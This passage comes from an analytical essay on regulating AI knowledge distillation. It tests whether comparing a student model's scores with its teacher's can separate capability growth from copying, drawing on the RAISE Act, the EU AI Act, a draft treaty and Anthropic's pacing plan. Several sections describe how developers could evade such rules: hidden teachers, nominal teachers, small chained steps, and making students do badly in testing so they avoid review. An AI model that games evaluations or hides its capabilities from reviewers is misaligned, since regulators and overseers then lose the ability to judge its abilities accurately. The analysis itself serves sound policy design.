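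This comparison is the opposite of a student-exceeds-teacher test, because the law covered students that resembled their teachers. Read literally, the definition excluded students much better than their teachers and students much worse, such as the smallest student of DeepSeek-R1. It also excluded students as large as their teachers, which included all the born-again networks. The clause applied only to students of models above the 10²⁶ limit, so it didn't cover students of those students either.

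In March 2026 the governor signed amendments that removed the clause, according to the law firm Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover*. Most of the changes bring the Act into line with a similar Californian law, so the removal may not reflect any judgment about distillation. The amended Act takes effect in January 2027. It keeps the limit of 10²⁶ operations, but fine-tuning and reinforcement learning now count towards the total. Later modifications to an earlier foundation model also count, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. Neither firm mentions the computation that went into a teacher. Training a new student from scratch on a frontier model's text does not obviously modify that model, so the student could probably stay outside the law if its own training stayed under the limit.

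The European Union's AI Act also counts operations. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, gives the limits as 10²³ for transparency duties and 10²⁵ for safety duties. In *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) quote a recital under which the total includes the computation used to generate synthetic data, but they conclude that the Act does not deal with distillation.

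Pistillo and Villalobos describe two ways a developer could use distillation to get around a regulatory limit on training computation. The developer can distil from a teacher below the limit to get a model that would normally take a training run above it. Or the developer can train a teacher above the limit, never release it, and sell a student that falls below. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that distillation and related methods cut the computation needed by up to a factor of ten. They suggest either regulating every student of a teacher above the limit, whatever the student's size, or lowering the limit tenfold for models trained this way.

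The factor of ten is a rough figure. Much of the evidence for it concerns model size, such as a student of the language model BERT that is 7.5 times smaller than its teacher. That doesn't show how much computation an equally good model would have needed without a teacher. In the plots of performance against training computation, the best distilled models save 60% of the computation, a factor of 2.5. The evidence also includes work on reinforcement learning, where reusing an earlier agent cut the computation needed to match that agent by a factor of 10 to 15, but cut the computation needed to surpass it by a factor of only 2 to 5. If language models behave similarly, catching up with a teacher takes much less computation than passing it, which would be a reason to treat the two differently.

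The strictest proposal comes from researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who want governments to postpone superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at every mental task. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a treaty led by the United States and China. *Article IV* of the draft bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations and requires governments to report runs above 10²² before they start. The ban on post-training begins at 10²³ operations, and *Article II* counts any further training of a model that predates the treaty as post-training, so distilling into such a model would be subject to the 10²³ limit.

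None of these articles mentions distillation, but *Article II* lists data generation and training algorithms among the "methods used to create frontier models", and *Article VIII* restricts research that improves those methods if it would make models more capable or AI development more efficient. A company could apply a known distillation recipe within the limits, but inventing a better one would be restricted research, whether or not any student outperformed its teacher.

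In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), proposes a speed limit to prevent what he calls full recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build their own successors without human involvement. In the passage that Häggström (2026) quotes in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, developers would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a frontier model "with significantly greater capabilities" to improve future frontier models. An agency could lengthen that period.

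Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving itself* (2026) attributes the gap between 14 days and Amodei's recommendation to commercial pressure. Häggström, who wants development to stop altogether, calculates that the 14-day wait would add up to only 84 days over six generations of models.

Under such a rule, a new model presumably could not write training text for the next frontier model during the wait, even if the student turned out worse than its teacher. An older model could teach at any time. Compressing the new model into a small, cheap one might also be allowed, since the student would not be a frontier model. Enforcing the rule requires comparing the new model with earlier frontier models, and the student's score is irrelevant to that comparison.

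So of all these texts, only the original RAISE Act compared a student with its teacher, and that comparison is gone.

### The test and four meanings of growth

To state the test exactly, write A(M) for the average score of model M on an agreed set of tests under agreed conditions. A distillation run counts as capability growth if

A(student) − A(teacher) > m

where m is a margin that the rule sets, possibly zero. Any other distillation run counts as copying.

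"Growth" could mean that after training the student scores higher than

- its teacher, which is what the test measures
- the same student before this training
- any model its developer already had
- the best model anyone had.

The best existing model is at least as good as the teacher, so a student that has advanced the frontier must also have beaten its teacher, and the test will detect this if m is zero. If the developer owns the teacher, a student that stays below the teacher can't be better than every model the developer already had. But beating the teacher doesn't show that a student has advanced the frontier or surpassed the developer's other models, because it may beat a mediocre teacher and still be far from the best.

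The table applies the four meanings to cases from earlier sections. It treats the team that ran each experiment as the developer and counts every model the team tested on the same task. Leads and gains are in percentage points.

| Student | Beyond its teacher? | Beyond its earlier state? | Beyond what its developer had? | Beyond the best existing model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest born-again DenseNet, CIFAR-100 | Yes, by 1.3 | Started from random weights | No, a larger network trained on labels was slightly better | No |
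| Noisy Student, last round, ImageNet | Yes, by 0.3 | Started from random weights | Yes | Yes |
| OLMo2-13B, general knowledge, unfiltered weak labels | Yes, by 31.6 | Yes, by 0.9 | No, Qwen3-14B was better untrained | No |
| Small model, household tasks, at its peak | Yes, by 13.9 | Yes, by 66.3 | Yes, if the teacher was its best model | Not tested |
| Qwen3-4B, mathematics, pushed past its teacher | Yes, by 2.0 | Yes, by 32.6 | No, a 30-billion-parameter model was better | No |
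| Qwen3-30B-Instruct, trained on its own programs | Yes, by 12.9 | Yes, by 12.9 | No, the thinking version was better untrained | No |
| Qwen3-4B, mathematics, on-policy distillation from the 30-billion-parameter model | No, 17.1 below | Yes, by 27.2 | Only if the teacher was someone else's | No |
| OpenThinker, trained on R1's reasoning, AIME 2024 | No, about 49 below | Yes, by 18.2 | Only if R1 doesn't count | No |
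| Qwen2.5-7B, new facts about disasters | No, 2 below the teacher with the article, but 89 above it without | Yes, by 89 | Yes, for use without the articles | Not tested |

With m at zero, the test would flag the first six students as capability growth. Of those, only Noisy Student is known to have passed the best existing model, and it had the smallest lead over its teacher. OLMo2-13B had the largest lead, but it had learned almost nothing.

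### False alarms

OLMo2-13B was about 31 points ahead of its teacher before the experiment began, so it would already have passed the test. Such false alarms are likely whenever the student is larger or better pretrained than its teacher. New frontier models are often in that position because, as Lu and Liu observed, their best available teacher tends to come from the previous generation. The test would therefore flag nearly every new frontier model that had learned anything from an older one. These models probably do represent capability growth, but most of it comes from pretraining, and a developer could skip distillation to avoid the rule and lose little.

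Self-distillation produces smaller false alarms. A born-again network learns from the same images as its teacher, gains about a point and mostly stops improving after a round or two, so it is not the runaway process that a law against AI improving AI is meant to prevent. The theory also showed that some of these leads reflect a poorly tuned teacher. Kim, Kotha and colleagues' two students were almost equally good, but one led its teacher by 0.28 nats per token and the other by 0.13. With a margin of 0.2, the test would classify the first as capability growth and the second as distillation.

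Training on weak labels is harder to classify because much of its effect is to elicit abilities the model already has. On many of Burns and colleagues' language tasks, a few examples in the prompt worked about as well as fine-tuning for the largest models. Anyone with access to the model could already have used those abilities, so calling the training "growth" seems wrong. But changing the sampling temperature recovered very little of what Qwen3-30B-Instruct gained from training on its own programs, so although the ability may already have been in the weights, users didn't have access to it.

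A regulator worried about what people can do with a model could compare the student after training with the best results anyone can get from it before training by changing the prompt or sampling method. Under this test, many of the weak-label cases would not count as capability growth, but the programming model still would. The test would take considerable effort, since a developer could always claim that a better prompt would have brought out the ability before training.

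### Misses

OpenThinker more than doubled its base model's score on AIME 2024 but remained about 49 points behind R1. Under the test, this would count as copying, which is right in the sense that R1 could already solve those problems. But suppose a dangerous ability requires a score of 60, a company's own model scores 30, and another company sells access to a model that scores 80. If the first company distils from that model and reaches 70, its model passes the threshold while still scoring 10 points below its teacher.

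How serious this is depends on the purpose of the rule. A rule meant to hold back the frontier doesn't need to cover a company that is catching up, but one meant to limit how many companies have a dangerous ability does, because distillation is one of the cheapest ways to acquire it. Open models complicate this because anyone can download them. One could argue that OpenThinker's developers already had all of its capabilities in R1, though not in a model small enough to run on modest hardware.

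Comparing scores does not measure how much computing power each model needs to run. A student that only matches its teacher's score may be a tenth of the size, in which case the same computers can run about ten times as many copies of it. That could matter a great deal if the copies do AI research. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026), also at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, points out that a model that needs 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train may run on only a few, which makes its use much harder to control than its training. Distillation makes its use even harder to control by further reducing the number of chips needed.

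The test also misses growth that happened earlier, in the teacher. Reinforcement learning made one copy of Qwen3-4B much better at mathematics, and ordinary distillation then brought another copy to about the same level. With a margin of one point, this counts as copying, which is a fair description of the distillation step. But the two steps together turned a model that solved 15% of the problems into one that solved 46%. A rule that exempts distillation therefore needs a separate rule for the training that produced the teacher. Otherwise, a company could do all its forbidden training on a model it never releases, then distil that model into another. Pistillo and Villalobos warn about this kind of hidden teacher.

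### Choosing the teacher

A developer who wants to pass the test has a good deal of control over the comparison, because the developer chooses the teacher.

A student may have several teachers. Tencent's speech recogniser was trained on transcripts that several systems had voted on, and Yun and colleagues combined steps from three teachers in a single solution. Suppose one teacher scores 90 in mathematics and 50 in programming, and another scores 50 and 90. Their student scores 85 in both, which is 5 points below the better teacher in each subject but 15 points above both teachers on the average of the two. Both comparisons are valid. Each of the student's skills was already present in one of its teachers, but no single model could previously do both mathematics and programming well, and some tasks need both. The argument that a student below its teacher can't have advanced the frontier doesn't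 hold here, because it assumes a single score.

A developer can raise the teacher's score as high as they like by giving it extra information. In one of Shenfeld and colleagues' experiments, the original model solved every tool-use task when its prompt included the relevant demonstration. No student can beat a teacher that scores 100%, so a developer who tests the teacher with the demonstration will always pass. The rule could require evaluators to test the teacher without it, but then the teacher in self-distillation is the student's earlier state, and any improvement counts as growth. Ordinary settings such as thinking mode create the same difficulty. In the experiment of Li, Xue and colleagues, thinking mode turned the students' small lead into a large deficit.

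A developer could also name a teacher that contributed little to the training. Suppose a company raises a model's score from 40 to 70 by reinforcement learning and takes 1% of its training text from a model that scores 75. The student scores below its nominal teacher, so the test would count the whole 30-point gain as distillation. To prevent this, the rule would have to set a minimum share of the training that a model must supply to count as a teacher, and the regulator would need the training records to check it.

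Any positive margin m can miss growth that happens in small steps. If m is 1 point, Noisy Student's second and third rounds both count as copying, because they added only 0.5 and 0.3 points. Ten rounds that each added 0.9 points would add 9 points in total, yet none would count as growth. Experiments and theory both suggest that a chain stalls long before ten useful rounds if nothing new is added, but developers can add unlabelled images, correct answers or larger students at each round. In chess experiments by Uzunoğlu and colleagues, a chain of successively larger students reached 48.2%, starting from a teacher at 6.9%.

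Comparing each student with the first teacher in its chain would fix this, if the rule also defined where a chain begins. Almost every model now builds in some way on an earlier one. R1, for example, was trained partly on text from an earlier version of R1.

### What the test could be used for

The test needs only the student, the teacher and a set of questions. An outside evaluator can run it without seeing the training data, which companies guard closely, and can repeat it if the result is in doubt. If the teacher is a commercial model, the evaluator can buy access to it as the developer did, provided its owner still offers it.

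Students distilled from a stronger model also rarely beat it, so a large share of routine runs would pass the test immediately. Yang, Lai and colleagues found no student that outperformed its teacher in 55 pairings, and none of DeepSeek's six students beat R1. If the rule concerns the frontier, clearing such runs is mostly safe, for the reason given earlier.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI already uses a comparison between models in this way. The code normally requires external evaluation of the riskiest models. According to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a developer can claim an exemption by showing that a model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies, with benchmark scores as part of the evidence. The exemption doesn't depend on whether one model taught the other, but a student that closely matches a well-examined teacher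 might be a natural candidate.

Because the test raises so many false alarms, failing it would have to lead to a review rather than a ban. The number of reviews would depend on the margin, which can't be much smaller than the noise, and on a 500-question test the noise may exceed 3 points. At a margin of 5 points, the household-task student, OLMo2-13B and the model trained on its own programs would need review, while the born-again network and the mathematics student that was pushed past its teacher would not. A reviewer could clear OLMo2-13B in minutes by checking its score before training.

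Noisy Student's last round would also need no review, although it is the only one in the table known to have advanced the frontier. Any margin small enough to flag it would also flag the born-again network, whose lead was four times as large. Using the relative reduction in errors instead of points doesn't help, because the born-again network made about 7% fewer errors than its teacher and Noisy Student about 2.5% fewer. Progress at the frontier often comes in small steps, and a small lead can matter more than a large one when the teacher is much stronger.

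The developer also has a reason to make the student do badly, since a low score means no review. The developer could submit the student before its final round of training, or test it with an unsuitable prompt. Evaluators would have to try to bring out the student's best performance, as OpenAI aims to do in testing under its *Preparedness Framework*.

The test would make most sense under something like the draft treaty, where new large training runs are illegal but people may go on using existing models. The best of those models could teach small students for years, and their level would be a fixed ceiling for every student. A student that exceeded it would be exactly what the treaty is meant to prevent. Comparing every student with the best pre-treaty model, whichever model taught it, would avoid most of the trouble with choosing a teacher. But the rule would then no longer depend on distillation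 and could apply to any kind of training.

### Other ways to draw the line

Scores before and after training measure how much a particular student gained. Comparing them would have shown that OLMo2-13B was a false alarm and would have flagged OpenThinker. But people distil to make the student better, so a law that allowed distillation but forbade large gains would forbid successful distillation. The comparison is also meaningless for a student that starts from random weights. The useful baseline there is the same network trained without a teacher, and for frontier models, training it would cost as much as training the model under review.

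For a law about the frontier, the best existing model is a better baseline than the teacher. Amodei's waiting period relies on this baseline because it requires deciding which new models have "significantly greater capabilities", and Anthropic's own version covers each model "that advances the frontier of capabilities". It doesn't matter whether a model's capabilities came from distillation, reinforcement learning or pretraining, so a developer gains nothing by relabelling one as another.

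Someone still has to define "significantly". Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises an estimate by the evaluation group METR that Anthropic's models had improved about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half, measured on a common capability index. The interval ran from 1.3 to 3 times. If a whole company's progress is that uncertain, deciding whether one model is significantly better than the last will often require judgment. The best existing model may also be unreleased, so a regulator would need access to models inside the companies. Amodei's proposals include outside evaluators who work in the labs with access like an employee's.

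Small steps remain a problem here too, because each new model raises the baseline for the next. A fixed standard avoids that. OpenAI's framework defines High and Critical levels for dangerous capabilities, and the company commits not to deploy a model at the High level until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. Amodei's plan, as Parekh (2026) describes it in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, includes capability thresholds that would block training or deployment when safety has not kept up. Pistillo and Villalobos mention another fixed standard, from an early draft of California's vetoed bill SB 1047, which covered any model likely to perform as well as one trained with 10²⁶ operations in 2024. A fixed standard counts a student that matches a dangerous teacher as dangerous, while the student-exceeds-teacher test misses it. But a fixed standard gives no warning of rapid capability growth below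 the threshold.

**Counting computation** has the advantage that a regulator can apply the limit before training starts, when nobody knows what the model will be able to do. For distillation, the result depends on whose computation counts. Running a model on one token takes about two operations per parameter, and training takes about three times as much. Suppose a student with 10 billion parameters trains on 10 trillion tokens written by a teacher with 100 billion, and the teacher had itself trained on 10 trillion tokens:

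| What counts | Total operations |
|---|---|
| Training the student | 0.6 × 10²⁴ |
| Training the student and running the teacher | 2.6 × 10²⁴ |
| Training the student, running the teacher and training the teacher | 8.6 × 10²⁴ |

The draft treaty's definition of a training run fits the top row, which is below the treaty's ban at 10²⁴. The European recital on synthetic data seems to fit the middle row. The bottom row comes closest to the compute needed to create the student's abilities from nothing, but it counts a teacher's training six times if the teacher has six students. Pistillo and Villalobos avoid choosing between the rows by proposing to regulate every student of a large enough teacher. That would also cover a tiny email classifier trained on a frontier model's labels, a problem the original RAISE Act avoided with its $5 million minimum.

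Pistillo and Villalobos also suggest counting fine-tuning only when it uses more than 15% of the original training computation. They base that figure on how much extra computation would detectably improve a pretrained model. By a published formula, lowering the loss by 2% takes 0.98^(−1/0.15) = 1.144 times the computation, or 14.4% more. But the formula describes more pretraining on ordinary text, and a teacher's worked solutions can improve a model with far less text. Hu, Lu and colleagues improved a model's reasoning with fewer than 920 of them. Nearly all the language-model distillation runs in earlier sections, including those with the largest gains, would fall far below 15%.

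Any fixed limit on computation also weakens with time. Barnett cites estimates that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. After two years, a training run at the limit could reach a level of ability that once took 9 to 3,600 times as much computation. Better distillation is one cause of this decline, which is presumably why the draft treaty restricts research into training methods as well as the size of runs.

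Records of what went into training would help show where a student's gain came from, a recurring question in the experiments. A developer could list each teacher, how much of the training text it supplied and what extra information it had, along with any correct answers, automatic checks, new data and reinforcement learning used. The records would show whether a model was a teacher in name only or had seen the solutions, and whether a chain of students was recycling the same information or adding more at every step. The draft treaty offers a model for training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations, under which governments would hand over all the training code and give inspectors supervised access to the data.

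Companies would resist disclosing their training records, since training data and methods are among their most valuable secrets, and someone would have to check that the records were complete. A summary could also miss the use of known correct answers. A model wrote all of DeepSeek's 600,000 reasoning examples, but DeepSeek checked most of the solutions against known answers and discarded the wrong ones. Calling this data "teacher output" would be accurate but would omit the filtering, which is one of the reasons the data was good.

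Records also don't show how much a student learned, so a regulator with complete records would still have to test the model. The household-task student passed its teacher through imitation alone, with no correct answers to learn from, because it was already better at part of the task. OpenThinker's record would list little besides R1's reasoning, and the record of a student that learned nothing would look much the same.
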